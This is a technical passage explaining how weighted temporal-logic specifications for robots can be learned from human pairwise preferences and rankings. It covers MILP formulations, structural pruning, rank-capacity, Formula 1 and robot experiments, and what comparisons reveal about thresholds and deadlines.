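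Treating each product of weights as a single unknown changes the problem, as Karagulle and colleagues show with a small example in their 2026 paper. Over two instants, the formula "always (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" has two time weights and two condition weights, which make four products. Dividing the product for y by the product for x cancels the time weight, so the ratio must be the same at both instants. A solver that treats the products as free could return 10 and 10 at the first instant and 10 and 12.5 at the second, which no weights can produce. Over a hundred instants, it would also have to find 200 unknowns instead of 102.

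### The logarithm

Logarithms turn the products into sums. If a margin h passes through two weights on its way up the formula, then

log(w₁ w₂ h) = log w₁ + log w₂ + log h.

The margin comes from a recorded trajectory, so log h is just a number. The unknowns are now the log-weights v = log w, and the expression is linear in them. The logarithm is also an increasing function, so the logarithm of a minimum is the minimum of the logarithms, and likewise for maximums. The score of an "and" becomes

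log r(φ and ψ) = min(v₁ + log r(φ), v₂ + log r(ψ)),

and the other operators change in the same way. After solving, the learner recovers each weight as w = exp(v). This is always positive, as the safety guarantee requires.

However, only positive numbers have logarithms. A robot that must "eventually reach the goal" spends most of its trip away from the goal, so most of its margins are negative even if it completes the task. Adding a constant to every margin would not help, because the weights multiply the margins and the shift would change which trajectory scores higher. Karagulle and colleagues instead remove the problematic margins before taking logarithms, a step they call *structural pruning*.

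### Pruning the tree

The first step is to represent the robustness calculation as a tree. Each operator or basic statement has one node for every instant at which the calculation uses it. The leaves contain the margins, and the root contains the final score.

Karagulle and colleagues use the formula "eventually, between instants 3 and 5, σ lies between 0 and 5" and the signal σ = (5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2), which starts at instant 0. The root of the formula's tree has three branches, one per instant, each with two leaves.

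| Instant | σ | Margin above 0 | Margin below 5 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The root takes the largest value in the last column, so the robustness is 2. The pruning algorithm compares each branch's sign with the root's. Instant 3 has a negative score and the root has a positive one, so the algorithm deletes that branch and both its leaves, including the 6. It then repeats the check inside the branches it has kept. The remaining values are 4, 1, 2 and 3, which all have logarithms.

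The deletion is harmless because a negative number can't be the largest of several numbers if one of them is positive. Positive weights don't alter this, since they never change a sign. The algorithm can therefore decide what to delete from the ordinary, unweighted robustness, before anyone knows the weights. With time weights w₃, w₄ and w₅, and condition weights a and b, the score of this signal is

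max(w₄ min(4a, b), w₅ min(2a, 3b)).

The weight w₃ has dropped out. It may still matter for another signal, because the algorithm prunes a separate tree for each trajectory.

For a trajectory that satisfies the formula, all the deletions happen under "or" and "eventually". Nothing is deleted under an "and", because it can only be positive if all its parts are. For a trajectory that violates the formula, the deletions happen under "and" and "always", where a positive part can never be the smallest. A robustness of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the weights are.

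Negation has to stay at the bottom of the tree for the same reason. If φ scores 2, then "not φ" scores −2, so at most one of them has a logarithm. A "not" in the middle of a formula would flip the sign between the root and the leaves below it. Karagulle and colleagues therefore push every negation inwards until it reaches a basic statement. For example, "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ", and "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ or not ψ". Negating a basic statement reverses its inequality. Rewriting the formula this way changes neither the scores nor the number of weights.

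### One comparison as one inequality

The delivery robot from the previous section had a weight w₁ on clearance and w₂ on punctuality. Trajectory A had margins of 4 and 1, and trajectory B had margins of 2 and 2. In natural logarithms,

log r(A) = min(v₁ + 1.39, v₂) and log r(B) = min(v₁ + 0.69, v₂ + 0.69).

For A to score higher, at least one of B's two entries has to lie below both of A's. The entry v₂ + 0.69 can't, because it is larger than v₂. The entry v₁ + 0.69 is always below v₁ + 1.39, so the only condition left is that it also lies below v₂:

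v₂ − v₁ > 0.69.

This is the earlier condition w₂ > 2w₁ in another form. The person's second answer, B over C, becomes v₂ − v₁ < 1.39. The wedge of possible weights is now a strip between two parallel lines.

In longer formulas, a comparison rarely comes down to a single inequality. Any of several entries could be the low one, and the 0–1 variables choose among them. The usual way to encode m = min(x₁, x₂) is

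m ≤ x₁, m ≤ x₂, m ≥ x₁ − M(1 − z₁), m ≥ x₂ − M(1 − z₂), z₁ + z₂ = 1,

where z₁ and z₂ are 0 or 1, and M is a number larger than any gap that can occur between x₁ and x₂. If z₁ is 1, the constraints force m to equal x₁, and the one with z₂ has no effect. Each comparison gets one more such variable, c, and the constraint

log r(s⁺) − log r(s⁻) ≥ ε − M(1 − c).

The solver can set a pair's c to 1 only if the log score of the preferred trajectory is at least ε higher than that of the other. It maximises the sum of the c values, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs. The small gap ε is needed because solvers can't handle strict inequalities. A fixed gap between log scores is a fixed ratio between the scores themselves, so multiplying all the root weights by the same number doesn't affect it.

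For trajectories that violate the formula, all the numbers left after pruning are negative, so the method takes logarithms of their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum. A robot that comes 3 units too close to people and arrives 1 unit late scores min(−3w₁, −w₂), which equals −max(3w₁, w₂). The logarithm of its violation is max(v₁ + log 3, v₂). When both trajectories in a pair violate the formula, the preferred one must have the smaller value. A pair with one satisfying and one violating trajectory needs no inequality, because no weights can change its order.

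The same log-weights must apply to both kinds of trajectory. Suppose the person who chose A over B also prefers the robot arriving 1 unit late to it coming 1 unit too close to people. This preference requires v₂ < v₁, which contradicts v₂ − v₁ > 0.69, even though both preferences could come from caring about clearance.

### Rankings and demonstrations

The learner can use the same program for a ranking by splitting it into pairs. If some weights reproduce the whole ranking, comparing each trajectory with the next one down is enough. Comparing all pairs matters when no weights do, because it penalizes a trajectory ranked ten places too high more than one ranked a single place too high.

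For demonstrations, Karagulle and colleagues propose maximising the sum of the demonstrated trajectories' weighted scores. The pruned trees and log-weights carry over, but the scores are exponentials of the program's variables, so their sum is no longer linear. The sum of the log-scores would be linear, but it is a different objective. More seriously, raising a weight can never lower the score of a trajectory that satisfies the formula, so if all the demonstrations satisfy it, setting every weight to its upper limit is optimal whatever the person demonstrated. The demonstrations can then influence the weights only if the objective also penalises large weights, which Karagulle and colleagues allow for. Their experiments use only comparisons and rankings, not demonstrations.

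### Five comparisons for a robot

The first experiment takes place in a simulated square room, 10 units on each side. A robot starts in the lower left corner and has 10 seconds to visit either a region in the lower right or one in the upper left. It then has another 10 seconds to reach a region in the upper right. It must stay inside the room and out of an unsafe square near the middle.

Karagulle and colleagues drew ten random sets of weights, generated a trajectory from each, and grouped the ten trajectories into five pairs. They then made up three sets of answers. The second differed from the first in one answer, and the third reversed all five. For each set, they solved the MILP and generated the trajectory with the highest score under the learned weights. They concluded that the method responds to even small changes in preferences, since the three trajectories were different.

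This is limited evidence. The formula has more than 60 weights for individual instants alone, so five answers will usually leave a large region of equally good weights. An exact solver returns one point from that region, but a different solver or starting point might return another. Some of the difference between the paths could come from how the solver chose among equally good weights rather than from the flipped answer. Solving the same five answers several times would show how much the path varies without any change in preferences. There were also no further comparisons to check whether the new paths suited the imagined user.

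### Four hours of Formula 1

The second experiment uses real rankings. Karagulle and colleagues learned the weights from the finishing orders of the Monza Grand Prix in 2021, 2022 and 2024, then tested the weights on the 2025 race. They left out 2023 because a false start had shortened that race from 53 laps to 51.

Their formula joins five requirements with "and", covering the share of laps completed, the starting position, the gap to the car in front, the lap times (corrected for fuel and pit stops), and the length of pit stops. The thresholds are loose. For example, the car has to start in 20th place or better, which every car in a field of 20 does. So the formula works more as a scoring function with adjustable weights than as a rule that separates good races from bad ones. It has more than 200 weights, mostly for individual laps, while three races of 20 cars provide at most 570 pairs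 to learn from.

The authors gave the solver the best of 10,000 random samples as a starting point and stopped it after four hours. For comparison, they ran random sampling alone 1,000 times, with 10,000 samples each time. They tested both methods with and without the cars that failed to start or finish, then repeated this with a formula that leaves out lap times. The table shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, with the mean and standard deviation for random sampling.

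| Formula | Non-finishers | Training, sampling | Training, MILP | Test, sampling | Test, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | left out | 86.7 ± 0.6 | 92.9 | 82.5 ± 2.6 | 81.7 |
| Full | included | 81.2 ± 0.8 | 85.3 | 78.8 ± 10.4 | 85.3 |
| No lap times | left out | 86.7 ± 0.7 | 93.9 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 81.7 |
| No lap times | included | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 90.2 | 78.9 ± 10.0 | 64.7 |

The MILP fits the training races better than sampling does. Its score of 92.9% is about ten standard deviations above the sampling average, so rerunning the sampler would be very unlikely to match it. The solver improved on its starting point by up to 7 percentage points.

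These weights are not proven to be optimal, though. A solver that stops early still has a best solution and an upper bound, and the gap between them is the most that the solution could improve. Karagulle and colleagues report the accuracy of the best solutions and acknowledge that the time limit removes the guarantee of a global optimum.

Some of the runs in the table seem to have stopped before finding the best weights. In an "and", a very large weight on a satisfied requirement keeps that requirement from deciding the score. So if all the cars meet the lap-time requirement, the full formula can produce any ranking that the shorter one can, and its best training accuracy should be at least as high. The full formula's accuracy was lower in both cases, at 92.9% against 93.9% and 85.3% against 90.2%. The solver may have run out of time on the larger problem. Retired cars that broke the lap-time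 requirement could account for some of the second gap.

The program's settings could also have reduced the number of pairs the full formula ordered correctly. The objective included a term for the size of the weights, with a coefficient of 0.2, so even a finished run would not have maximised only the number of correct pairs. The solver also needs a lower limit on each weight, since log w falls without bound as w approaches zero. Karagulle and colleagues proved that weights between 0 and 1 are enough, but their proof allows weights arbitrarily close to zero. If the limits were 0.5 and 1, no weight could be more than twice another, and even an exact solver could not fit the answer "A over B" for the delivery robot.

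Fitting the training races better did not reliably improve predictions. Without the non-finishers, the MILP gained more than 6 points on the training races and lost 0.8 on the test race. That loss is about one of the 153 pairs formed by the 18 finishers in the 2025 race. With the non-finishers included, the full formula beat the sampling average on the test race by 6.5 points, but the formula without lap times fell 14 points below it. The authors attribute this shortfall to overfitting and suggest a stronger penalty or a more representative formula.

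A single test race is weak evidence about either result. The 20 cars form 190 pairs, 36 of which match a finisher with one of the two cars that didn't finish. Ranking those two cars first instead of last would lower test accuracy by 19 percentage points, which probably explains why the accuracy of random sampling varies so much when they are included. Both MILP results are within one and a half standard deviations of the random sampling average.

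The learned weights also depended on which cars the data included. The authors concluded that starting position mattered most only when they left out cars that failed to start or finish. When they included those cars, lap times ranked first in importance, laps completed rose from last to second, and starting position fell to third. A team that wanted advice on strategy would therefore get a different answer depending on whether the data included those cars.

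## Which preference orders can a weighted formula not express?

A person can answer every question consistently and still want a ranking that no weights produce, in which case even an exact solver will leave some of her pairs in the wrong order. In 2026, Karagulle and colleagues introduced two definitions for this problem. A formula is *rank-realizable* over a set of signals if every strict ranking of the set (one without ties) results from some choice of positive weights. For four signals, the formula has to produce all 4! = 24 strict rankings. The formula's *rank-capacity* is the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable. A capacity of ten means only that the formula is rank-realizable over some set of ten signals, and it will still fail on a set of two identical signals.

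Rank-capacity resembles *VC-dimension* in machine learning, which is the size of the largest set of items that a family of yes/no classifiers can label in every possible way. But n items have 2ⁿ labelings and n! rankings, and Karagulle and colleagues point out that results about VC-dimension do not carry over. For example, by Sauer's lemma, the number of ways a family with VC-dimension k can label n items grows no faster than a polynomial of degree k. Cibulka and Kynčl (2011), in *Tight bounds on the maximum size of a set of permutations*, study a version for rankings, in which k is the size of the largest group of items that appears in all k! orders. Even if k is 2, the number of rankings of all n items can grow exponentially. A low rank-capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that a formula produces few rankings of a large set.

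### Four trajectories and one ratio

Karagulle and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the formula "x is at least 0 and y is at least 0" and four signals. For the delivery robot, x could be the clearance margin and y the time to spare.

| Trajectory | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

The score is min(w₁x, w₂y), and only the ratio q = w₂/w₁ affects the ranking. If one trajectory has a larger x and a smaller y than another, it scores higher exactly when q is greater than the other's x divided by its own y. Trajectory 1 therefore beats trajectory 2 when q is above 2 ÷ 1/8 = 16. In the same way, 1 beats 3 above q = 4, 1 beats 4 above q = 1, 2 beats 3 above q = 1, 2 beats 4 above q = 1/4, and 3 beats 4 above q = 1/16. Increasing q from near zero gives these rankings, best first:

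| Ratio q | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The formula produces six of the 24 rankings. Karagulle and colleagues list seven, but they omit 3, 2, 4, 1, which the weights (1, 1/2) produce, and include two impossible rankings, 3, 2, 1, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 1. The first is impossible because q has to be below 1 to rank 3 over 2 and above 1 to rank 1 over 4. The second is impossible because q has to be above 1 to rank 2 over 3 and below 1 to rank 4 over 1.

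The count would be seven for slightly different signals. If trajectory 1 had y = 1/7, it would overtake trajectory 4 at q = 7/8, and the ranking 3, 2, 1, 4 would appear for q between 7/8 and 1. With the original numbers, two pairs swap at the same value of q.

The example is equivalent to the *unfolding model* from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point on a line and ranks objects by how close they are to it. Because y = 1/x for all four trajectories, the logarithm of the score is a constant minus the distance between log x and ½ log q, so ½ log q is the ideal point. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) gives the number of rankings of m objects as 1 + m(m − 1)/2 if all the midpoints between pairs of objects differ, which makes seven for four objects. Here the base-2 logarithms of x are 3, 1, −1 and −3, which are equally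 spaced, so some midpoints coincide. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives 2n − 2 rankings for n equally spaced points, which confirms the six in the example.

This formula can represent a person who has one favourite balance between clearance and spare time and likes trajectories less the further they are from it. It can't represent someone who prefers both extremes to the compromises, with a ranking such as 1, 4, 2, 3. Choosing other signals doesn't help much, because each pair swaps order at most once as q increases, so the formula can produce at most four of the six rankings of any three signals. Its rank-capacity is therefore 2.

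### Writing the rule twice

Call the formula φ. The formula "φ or φ" is true exactly when φ is true, but an engineer who writes it this way gets a separate set of weights for each copy. With the weights on the copies themselves set to 1, the score is

max(min(ax, by), min(cx, dy)).

Karagulle and colleagues choose a = 8δ₁, b = δ₂/2, c = δ₃/2 and d = 8δ₄. If all four δs lie between 1/4 and 1, then trajectories 1, 2, 3 and 4 score exactly δ₄, δ₃, δ₂ and δ₁. The δs can be in any order, so "φ or φ" produces all 24 rankings. (The paper lets the δs go down to 1/8, which is too low for the scores to be independent.) For the ranking 1, 4, 2, 3, one choice is a = 6.4, b = 0.3, c = 0.35 and d = 7.2:

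| Trajectory | min(6.4x, 0.3y) | min(0.35x, 7.2y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

Each copy has its own favourite balance, and a trajectory gets the better of its two scores.

The formula "φ and φ" has just as many weights but can express only the rankings that φ already can. A minimum of minimums is a single minimum, so the formula's score reduces to min(Ax, By), where A is the smaller of the two weight products acting on x, and B is the smaller of the two acting on y. The number of weights alone therefore doesn't determine how many rankings a formula can express.

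Ordinary robustness doesn't depend on repetition in this way, because the maximum of two equal numbers is that number. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) list this property, called *idempotence*, among those they want from a robustness score. They also argue more generally that rewriting a formula without changing its meaning should not change its score. Both principles fail when repeated copies can be weighted freely.

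An engineer is unlikely to write "φ or φ" on purpose, but ordinary rewriting can also duplicate a condition. Suppose the robot must keep clear of people and arrive on time at either the front door or the back door. The engineer could write this as

- "clear, and (front on time or back on time)", or
- "(clear and front on time) or (clear and back on time)".

Both versions mean the same thing, but the longer one has two weights on clearance. Suppose that each door has one trip with 4 units of clearance and 1 of spare time, and another with 2 of each. At each door, a customer prefers the trip with more clearance, and she prefers either front-door trip to either back-door trip. The longer version can express this ranking by using smaller weights throughout its back-door part.

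The shorter version can't express this order. Let w be its clearance weight. For the back-door trip with more clearance to win, the weight on back-door punctuality has to be more than 2w, as in the earlier delivery example. The other back-door trip then scores 2w. The front-door trip with 2 units of each can't outrank it, because its clearance caps its score at 2w. The customer's answers and the set of acceptable trips would be the same under both versions, but the learned preferences would differ because of how the engineer wrote the rule.

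### A test for all rankings at once

Checking every ranking separately quickly becomes impractical as the number of signals grows, since just twelve signals have 479,001,600 possible rankings. Karagulle and colleagues instead look for a single set of weights from which small changes would produce every ranking.

Their method uses the product of all the weights between the outermost operator and a basic statement at one instant, which they call a *base weight*. In the score of any signal, one weighted margin usually wins every minimum and maximum on its way up the formula and becomes the final score. The route it takes is the signal's *critical path*. The method searches for weights that meet three conditions:

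- every signal scores exactly 1;
- each signal has only one critical path;
- no two signals have critical paths that start from the same statement at the same instant.

If such weights exist, a small enough change to the base weight at the start of a signal's critical path raises or lowers that signal's score without altering the critical paths or the other signals' scores. Since all the scores start equal, such changes can put the signals in any order. In the example, setting all four δs to 1 gives such weights for "φ or φ", with a, b, c and d each determining the score of a different trajectory. φ alone has only two base weights, so it can pass this test for at most two signals.

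The search is a mixed-integer linear program. For every signal and every part of the formula, one 0–1 variable indicates whether the score is at most 1 and another whether it is at least 1. A basic statement is critical if both hold. For an "and" with a score of 1, all the parts must score at least 1 and exactly one may score at most 1. These inequalities are reversed for an "or". All non-critical products must differ from 1 by at least a margin ε, which the solver maximizes. The signals pass if the largest ε is positive. The constraints are linear in the logarithms of the weights, as in the exact learning method. To find a lower bound on rank-capacity, the program also treats the signals' margins as unknowns and searches for any d signals that pass.

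Karagulle and colleagues present the test as sufficient but not necessary for rank-realizability. If it fails, the formula may be unable to produce some ranking, or it may produce them all but lack a suitable starting point. Trying every ranking would settle the question, but this requires solving one learning problem per ranking. Rank-realizability is easy to rule out when one trajectory has margins at least as large as another's for every basic statement at every instant. The first trajectory can then never score lower than the second, so at least half of all rankings are impossible. Some rankings can still be impossible when no such pair exists. Karagulle and colleagues leave finding efficient necessary conditions comparable to their sufficient one as an open problem.

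### When base weights cannot move separately

The claim that the test is sufficient needs a further condition, because the proof assumes that the base weights on the critical paths can change independently. They can in "φ or φ", where every basic statement has its own weight, but may not under "always" or "eventually", which reuse the same inner weights at every instant.

Take "always (x is at least 0 and y is at least 0)" over two instants, and four signals that have one margin of 1 and three of 9. The margin of 1 is in a different place for each:

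| Signal | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|
| P | x at instant 0 |
| Q | y at instant 0 |
| R | x at instant 1 |
| S | y at instant 1 |

With all weights equal to 1, every signal scores 1 and has its own critical path, so the set passes. However, each base weight is a time weight multiplied by a condition weight. The base weights that determine the scores of P and S therefore always multiply to the product of all four weights, and so do those for Q and R. P and S can't both outrank Q and R, because their product would then have to be larger. This remains true however much the weights change, and only eight of the 24 rankings are possible. In these, either P and S or Q and R take first and last place.

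Passing the published test proves rank-realizability for formulas without temporal operators. For formulas with temporal operators, the test is sufficient only if it also requires the critical base weights to be independent.

### A robot, and several ways of writing one rule

Karagulle and colleagues applied the test to the robot task from their 2025 work, in which a robot visits one of two regions, continues to a third and avoids an unsafe square. They generated twelve satisfying trajectories with random weights, and the set failed the test. They attribute the failure to several trajectories that differ very little over time, which makes them hard to place in every possible order. This explanation is plausible, but the failed test does not show that any particular ranking is impossible.

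For the same formula, the program reported a rank-capacity of at least 45. The solver did not return an answer within an hour for more than 45 signals, so the true capacity may be higher. But the capacity search may choose any signals, including ones that would require the robot to jump across the room. A high capacity is therefore weak evidence about the trajectories a real robot can follow, and a designer should test the trajectories that people will actually compare. The bound of 45 also assumes that the base weights can vary independently, which the program does not check.

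A second experiment compared logically equivalent formulas. Let B stand for "x is at least 0 or y is at least 0", and let A stand for "always B" from instant 0 to T. The tables show the lower bounds on capacity that the solver found with a limit of one hour per program.

| Formula | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A or A | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A and A | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| (A or A) and (A or A) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
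| A or A or A or A | 8 | 16 | 24 |

| Formula without "always" | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| B | 2 |
| B or B | 2 |
| B and B | 4 |
| (B or B) and (B or B) | 4 |
| (B and B) and (B and B) | 8 |
| two copies of "(B or B) and (B or B)", joined by "or" | 6 |

Doubling A always doubles the bound, but doubling B does so only with "and". "B or B" is a maximum of maximums, so it reduces to B, just as "φ and φ" reduces to φ with minimums. The last formula mentions x and y sixteen times, twice as often as the one above it, yet its bound is smaller. Its capacity may be higher than the solver found.

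The results for A need more caution because A reuses its inner weights over time. At T = 3, it has four time weights and two condition weights, so only five base weights can change independently. The argument from separate critical paths requires six independent weights to establish a capacity of 6. It therefore does not prove that A has this capacity, although A's capacity could still be 6.

### Limits that rewriting cannot remove

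However the engineer writes the rule, positive weights keep satisfying trajectories above violating ones. If eight of twelve trajectories satisfy the formula and four violate it, weights can produce at most 8! × 4! = 967,680 strict rankings, or one in 495 of those possible. Trajectories with zero robustness all tie, ranking between the satisfying and violating ones, so no weights can strictly rank a set that contains two or more of them. For safety rules, keeping satisfying trajectories above violating ones is the reason for using the method. The ties are usually an unintended result of how the engineer wrote the formula, as with the stop sign.

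Even the product of the two factorials can be too high, because the same weights have to rank both the satisfying and the violating signals. Karagulle and colleagues propose running the test separately on each group, which can miss conflicts between them. In the delivery example, weights can put trajectories A and B in either order, and the same is true of arriving 1 unit late and coming 1 unit too close to people. Both pairs therefore pass separately, but no weights rank A above B and also rank arriving late above coming too close, though the other three combinations are possible. Separate runs also don't check that the two groups' critical paths start from different statements, as they must.

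### The cost of extra capacity

If a weighted formula can produce every ranking of the training trajectories, it will fit any consistent set of answers perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the formula suits the person. With such a formula, her answers determine her preference on an untested pair only if it follows by transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C).

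In the four-trajectory example, if she prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 4, φ implies that q is above 1, so trajectory 2 must beat trajectory 3, and both must beat trajectory 4. Her one answer therefore settles four of the six pairs. With "φ or φ", it settles only the pair she was asked about. If she does have a single favourite balance, the more flexible formula needs more answers to find it and has more ways to fit her mistakes.

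The number of reachable rankings also limits how quickly a learner can identify the person's ranking, since each answer at best halves the number of rankings left. For twelve trajectories, φ can produce at most 67 rankings, so seven well-chosen answers are enough. A formula that can produce all 479,001,600 rankings needs at least 29 answers, even if the person makes no mistakes.

Most models fall between these extremes. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) shows that if people rank n objects by distance from an ideal point in d dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows roughly as n²ᵈ once n exceeds d + 1. For scores that are weighted sums of d features, *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of rankings that is also polynomial in n, with an exponent proportional to d. The same kind of bound applies to a weighted formula, because each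 comparison of two weighted margins is a linear inequality in the log-weights. With a fixed number of weights, the number of answers needed can therefore grow slowly as trajectories are added, but each extra independent weight can increase it.

An engineer can limit this drawback by starting with the version of the rule that repeats the fewest conditions and adding a copy only if it improves predictions on comparisons not used in training. Counting weights can't reliably replace that check. In the Formula 1 experiment, the shorter formula had the largest gap between training and test accuracy.

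## Can comparisons reveal thresholds, deadlines and the formula itself?

Even a complete ranking does not show where the acceptable trajectories end. If a customer ranks 20 delivery trips from best to worst, the line between acceptable and unacceptable trips could fall in any of 21 places, all consistent with her ranking.

### Thresholds

Comparisons based on robustness can also fail to reveal a threshold. In the formula "always x is at least c", let x be the robot's distance from the nearest person and c an unknown threshold. A trajectory's robustness is its smallest value of x, minus c. Raising c by 1 lowers every trajectory's robustness by 1, so the ranking is the same for every c. More comparisons therefore would not show whether the customer wants the robot to stay at least one metre away or three.

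With two conditions at a single instant, "x is at least c and y is at least d", the score is

min(x − c, y − d) = min(x, y − (d − c)) − c.

The final −c is the same for every trajectory, so the thresholds affect the order only through the difference d − c. For example, suppose trip A has x = 5 and y = 2, and trip B has x = 3 and y = 3. A outranks B exactly when c exceeds d by more than 1, as it does in both pairs of thresholds below.

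| c | d | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Both trips are acceptable under the first pair and unacceptable under the second. The same is true of longer formulas once every "not" applies directly to a basic statement. Adding the same amount to every margin then adds that amount to the robustness, because minimums and maximums shift by as much as their inputs do. If all the thresholds are unknown, comparisons can at best determine them relative to one another.

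### Deadlines

Moving a deadline can change how two trips rank because it changes which part of each trip counts. For example, the specification might be "reach the goal within b seconds". Trip A is 3 units inside the goal at second 8, and trip B is 1 unit inside at second 4. Each trip is 1 unit outside the goal at all other seconds.

| Deadline b | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 | −1 | −1 |
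| from 4 to just below 8 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 or more | 3 | 1 |

If the customer prefers A, b must be at least 8. If she prefers B, b must lie between 4 and 8. The second conclusion is less reliable because she may simply like early arrivals, in which case she would choose B even with a one-minute deadline.

Weights on the time steps can represent this taste. With a large enough weight on second 4, B outranks A for any deadline of 4 seconds or more, so a preference for B no longer puts an upper limit on b. A preference for A still implies that b is at least 8, because a late trip ranks below a punctual one under any positive weights.

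Weights also affect how much comparisons reveal about thresholds. Suppose "always x is at least c" covers two instants, with a weight of 1 on the first and w on the second. Trip P has distances of 3 and 10, and trip Q has 10 and 2. If w is known to be 2, Q ranks first when c is below 1 and P ranks first when c is above 1, so the preference shows which side of 1 c is on. If w is unknown, a preference for Q rules out only thresholds from 2 to 3. Between those values, P satisfies the formula and Q violates it, so P ranks first whatever the weight. For any other c, some weight puts Q first.

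### What each answer eliminates

Shah and colleagues base their method on that last kind of inference and need no score. They assume that preferences are membership-respecting, meaning that an unacceptable trajectory never ranks as high as an acceptable one. The learner keeps a set of candidate specifications and removes those that conflict with an answer.

If the unknown time limit for their car is 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 minutes and the unknown minimum distance is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres, there are 25 candidates. Trip A takes 20 minutes and never comes closer than 3 metres to another car. Trip B takes 10 minutes and comes within 1 metre.

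| Answer | Candidates it eliminates | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A is acceptable | those that reject A | 19 |
| A is unacceptable | those that accept A | 6 |
| A is better than B | those that accept B and reject A | 2 |
| B is better than A | those that accept A and reject B | 4 |
| A and B are equally good | those that accept exactly one | 6 |
| A and B cannot be compared | none | 0 |

The preference for A rules out a distance of 1 metre combined with a limit of 10 or 15 minutes. A "yes" to A rules out far more combinations, because it places A on the acceptable side of the boundary.

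Shah and colleagues note that a specification that accepts every trajectory is consistent with any preference order, as is one that rejects every trajectory. Comparisons can't eliminate either because neither ever accepts one trajectory and rejects another. If one of them is among the candidates and isn't the right one, only a label or a counterexample can remove it.

Comparisons work best when each of two candidate formulas accepts a trajectory that the other rejects. If one accepts only x and the other accepts only y, any answer about x and y except "cannot be compared" eliminates at least one candidate. No such pair of trajectories exists when one candidate is a stricter version of the other, as with "keep three metres away" and "keep two metres away". If the owner always prefers more distance, comparisons cannot distinguish these two.

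This assumption can fail, for example because some drivers prefer a rolling stop to a full one. If the candidate formulas are possible versions of the traffic law, that one answer eliminates the correct law. The learned formula therefore has to describe what the person finds acceptable, with the law imposed separately. Shah and colleagues take this approach with the tile robot by giving it the lava and charging rules from the start.

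When the assumption holds, a few labels can classify many trips. A "yes" to one trip also applies to every trip that the owner ranks at least as high, and a "no" applies to every trip that she ranks no higher. If she had ranked a thousand trips from best to worst, the learner could find where "yes" changes to "no" in at most ten questions by asking about the middle trip, discarding half the list and repeating.

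### Choosing the next question

A learner rarely has a full ranking, so it has to decide at each step whether to ask for a comparison or a label. Shah and colleagues give each type of question a price, such as 4 for a label and 1 for a comparison. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick two candidates that fit all the answers so far, and find up to four trajectories that tell them apart.
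2. From those trajectories, choose the label question and the comparison that would leave the fewest of the picked candidates in the worst case.
3. Give each question a loss, which is its price divided by the higher of the two prices, times the fraction of candidates expected to remain.
4. Choose between the two questions at random, favouring the one with the lower loss.

The learner can estimate the loss in step 3 in two ways. The first assumes the worst possible answer, excluding "cannot be compared" because the worst case would then always be no progress. The second uses the average loss of that type of question so far, which steers the learner away from comparisons if the person keeps saying that she can't compare. A standard bandit algorithm, which learns by repeated trial which option works best, learns which estimate to follow.

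When the loss penalizes a label question 8 times as heavily as a comparison, a comparison that eliminates no candidates has a loss of 1/8, the same as a label that eliminates seven eighths of them. The learner can therefore spend many rounds on unhelpful comparisons, but because its choice is random, it eventually asks an informative label question. Shah and colleagues use this to prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm finds the right specification after finitely many questions, provided that the specification is among the candidates.

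There are infinitely many automata, so the learner looks for the smallest one that fits the answers. It fixes a number of states and uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes/no variables can satisfy given constraints. The variables describe which state each word ends in and which states accept. If the person prefers word v to word w, a constraint requires v's final state to accept whenever w's does. If no automaton of that size fits, the learner tries a larger one.

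The smallest automaton that fits may still be wrong, so the method also needs *equivalence queries*, in which the learner presents a complete specification and the teacher either confirms it or returns a trajectory that it misclassifies. A person who can't write a formula usually can't check one either. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such queries are often impractical and that practitioners approximate them by testing samples.

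### How many labels comparisons save

When the tile robot had to learn the dryer rule, the simulated teacher could not compare about a tenth of the pairs. As the penalty for requesting a label rose, the learner replaced labels with comparisons, asking for about two extra comparisons for each label avoided. L\*, the classic algorithm for learning automata from labels and equivalence queries, needed 11 labels. The new method needed fewer than 11 once the penalty for a label was four times that for a comparison, although it asked more questions in total.

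In the test on time and distance limits, an average of 2.4 comparisons replaced one label across 100 random targets, a similar rate. When labels took little effort to obtain, allowing comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels, because the learner chose comparisons over good label questions.

The program's random preferences probably make comparisons look more useful than they would be with a real car owner. When two trips were both acceptable or both unacceptable, the program strictly preferred one only about a third of the time, and most of the other answers were ties, which eliminate many candidates. For example, a real owner would prefer trip A (20 minutes, 3 metres) to a trip that takes 25 minutes and comes within 1 metre, because A is both faster and safer. That answer eliminates nothing, since every candidate that accepts the worse trip also accepts A. A tie would eliminate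 five of the 25 candidates.

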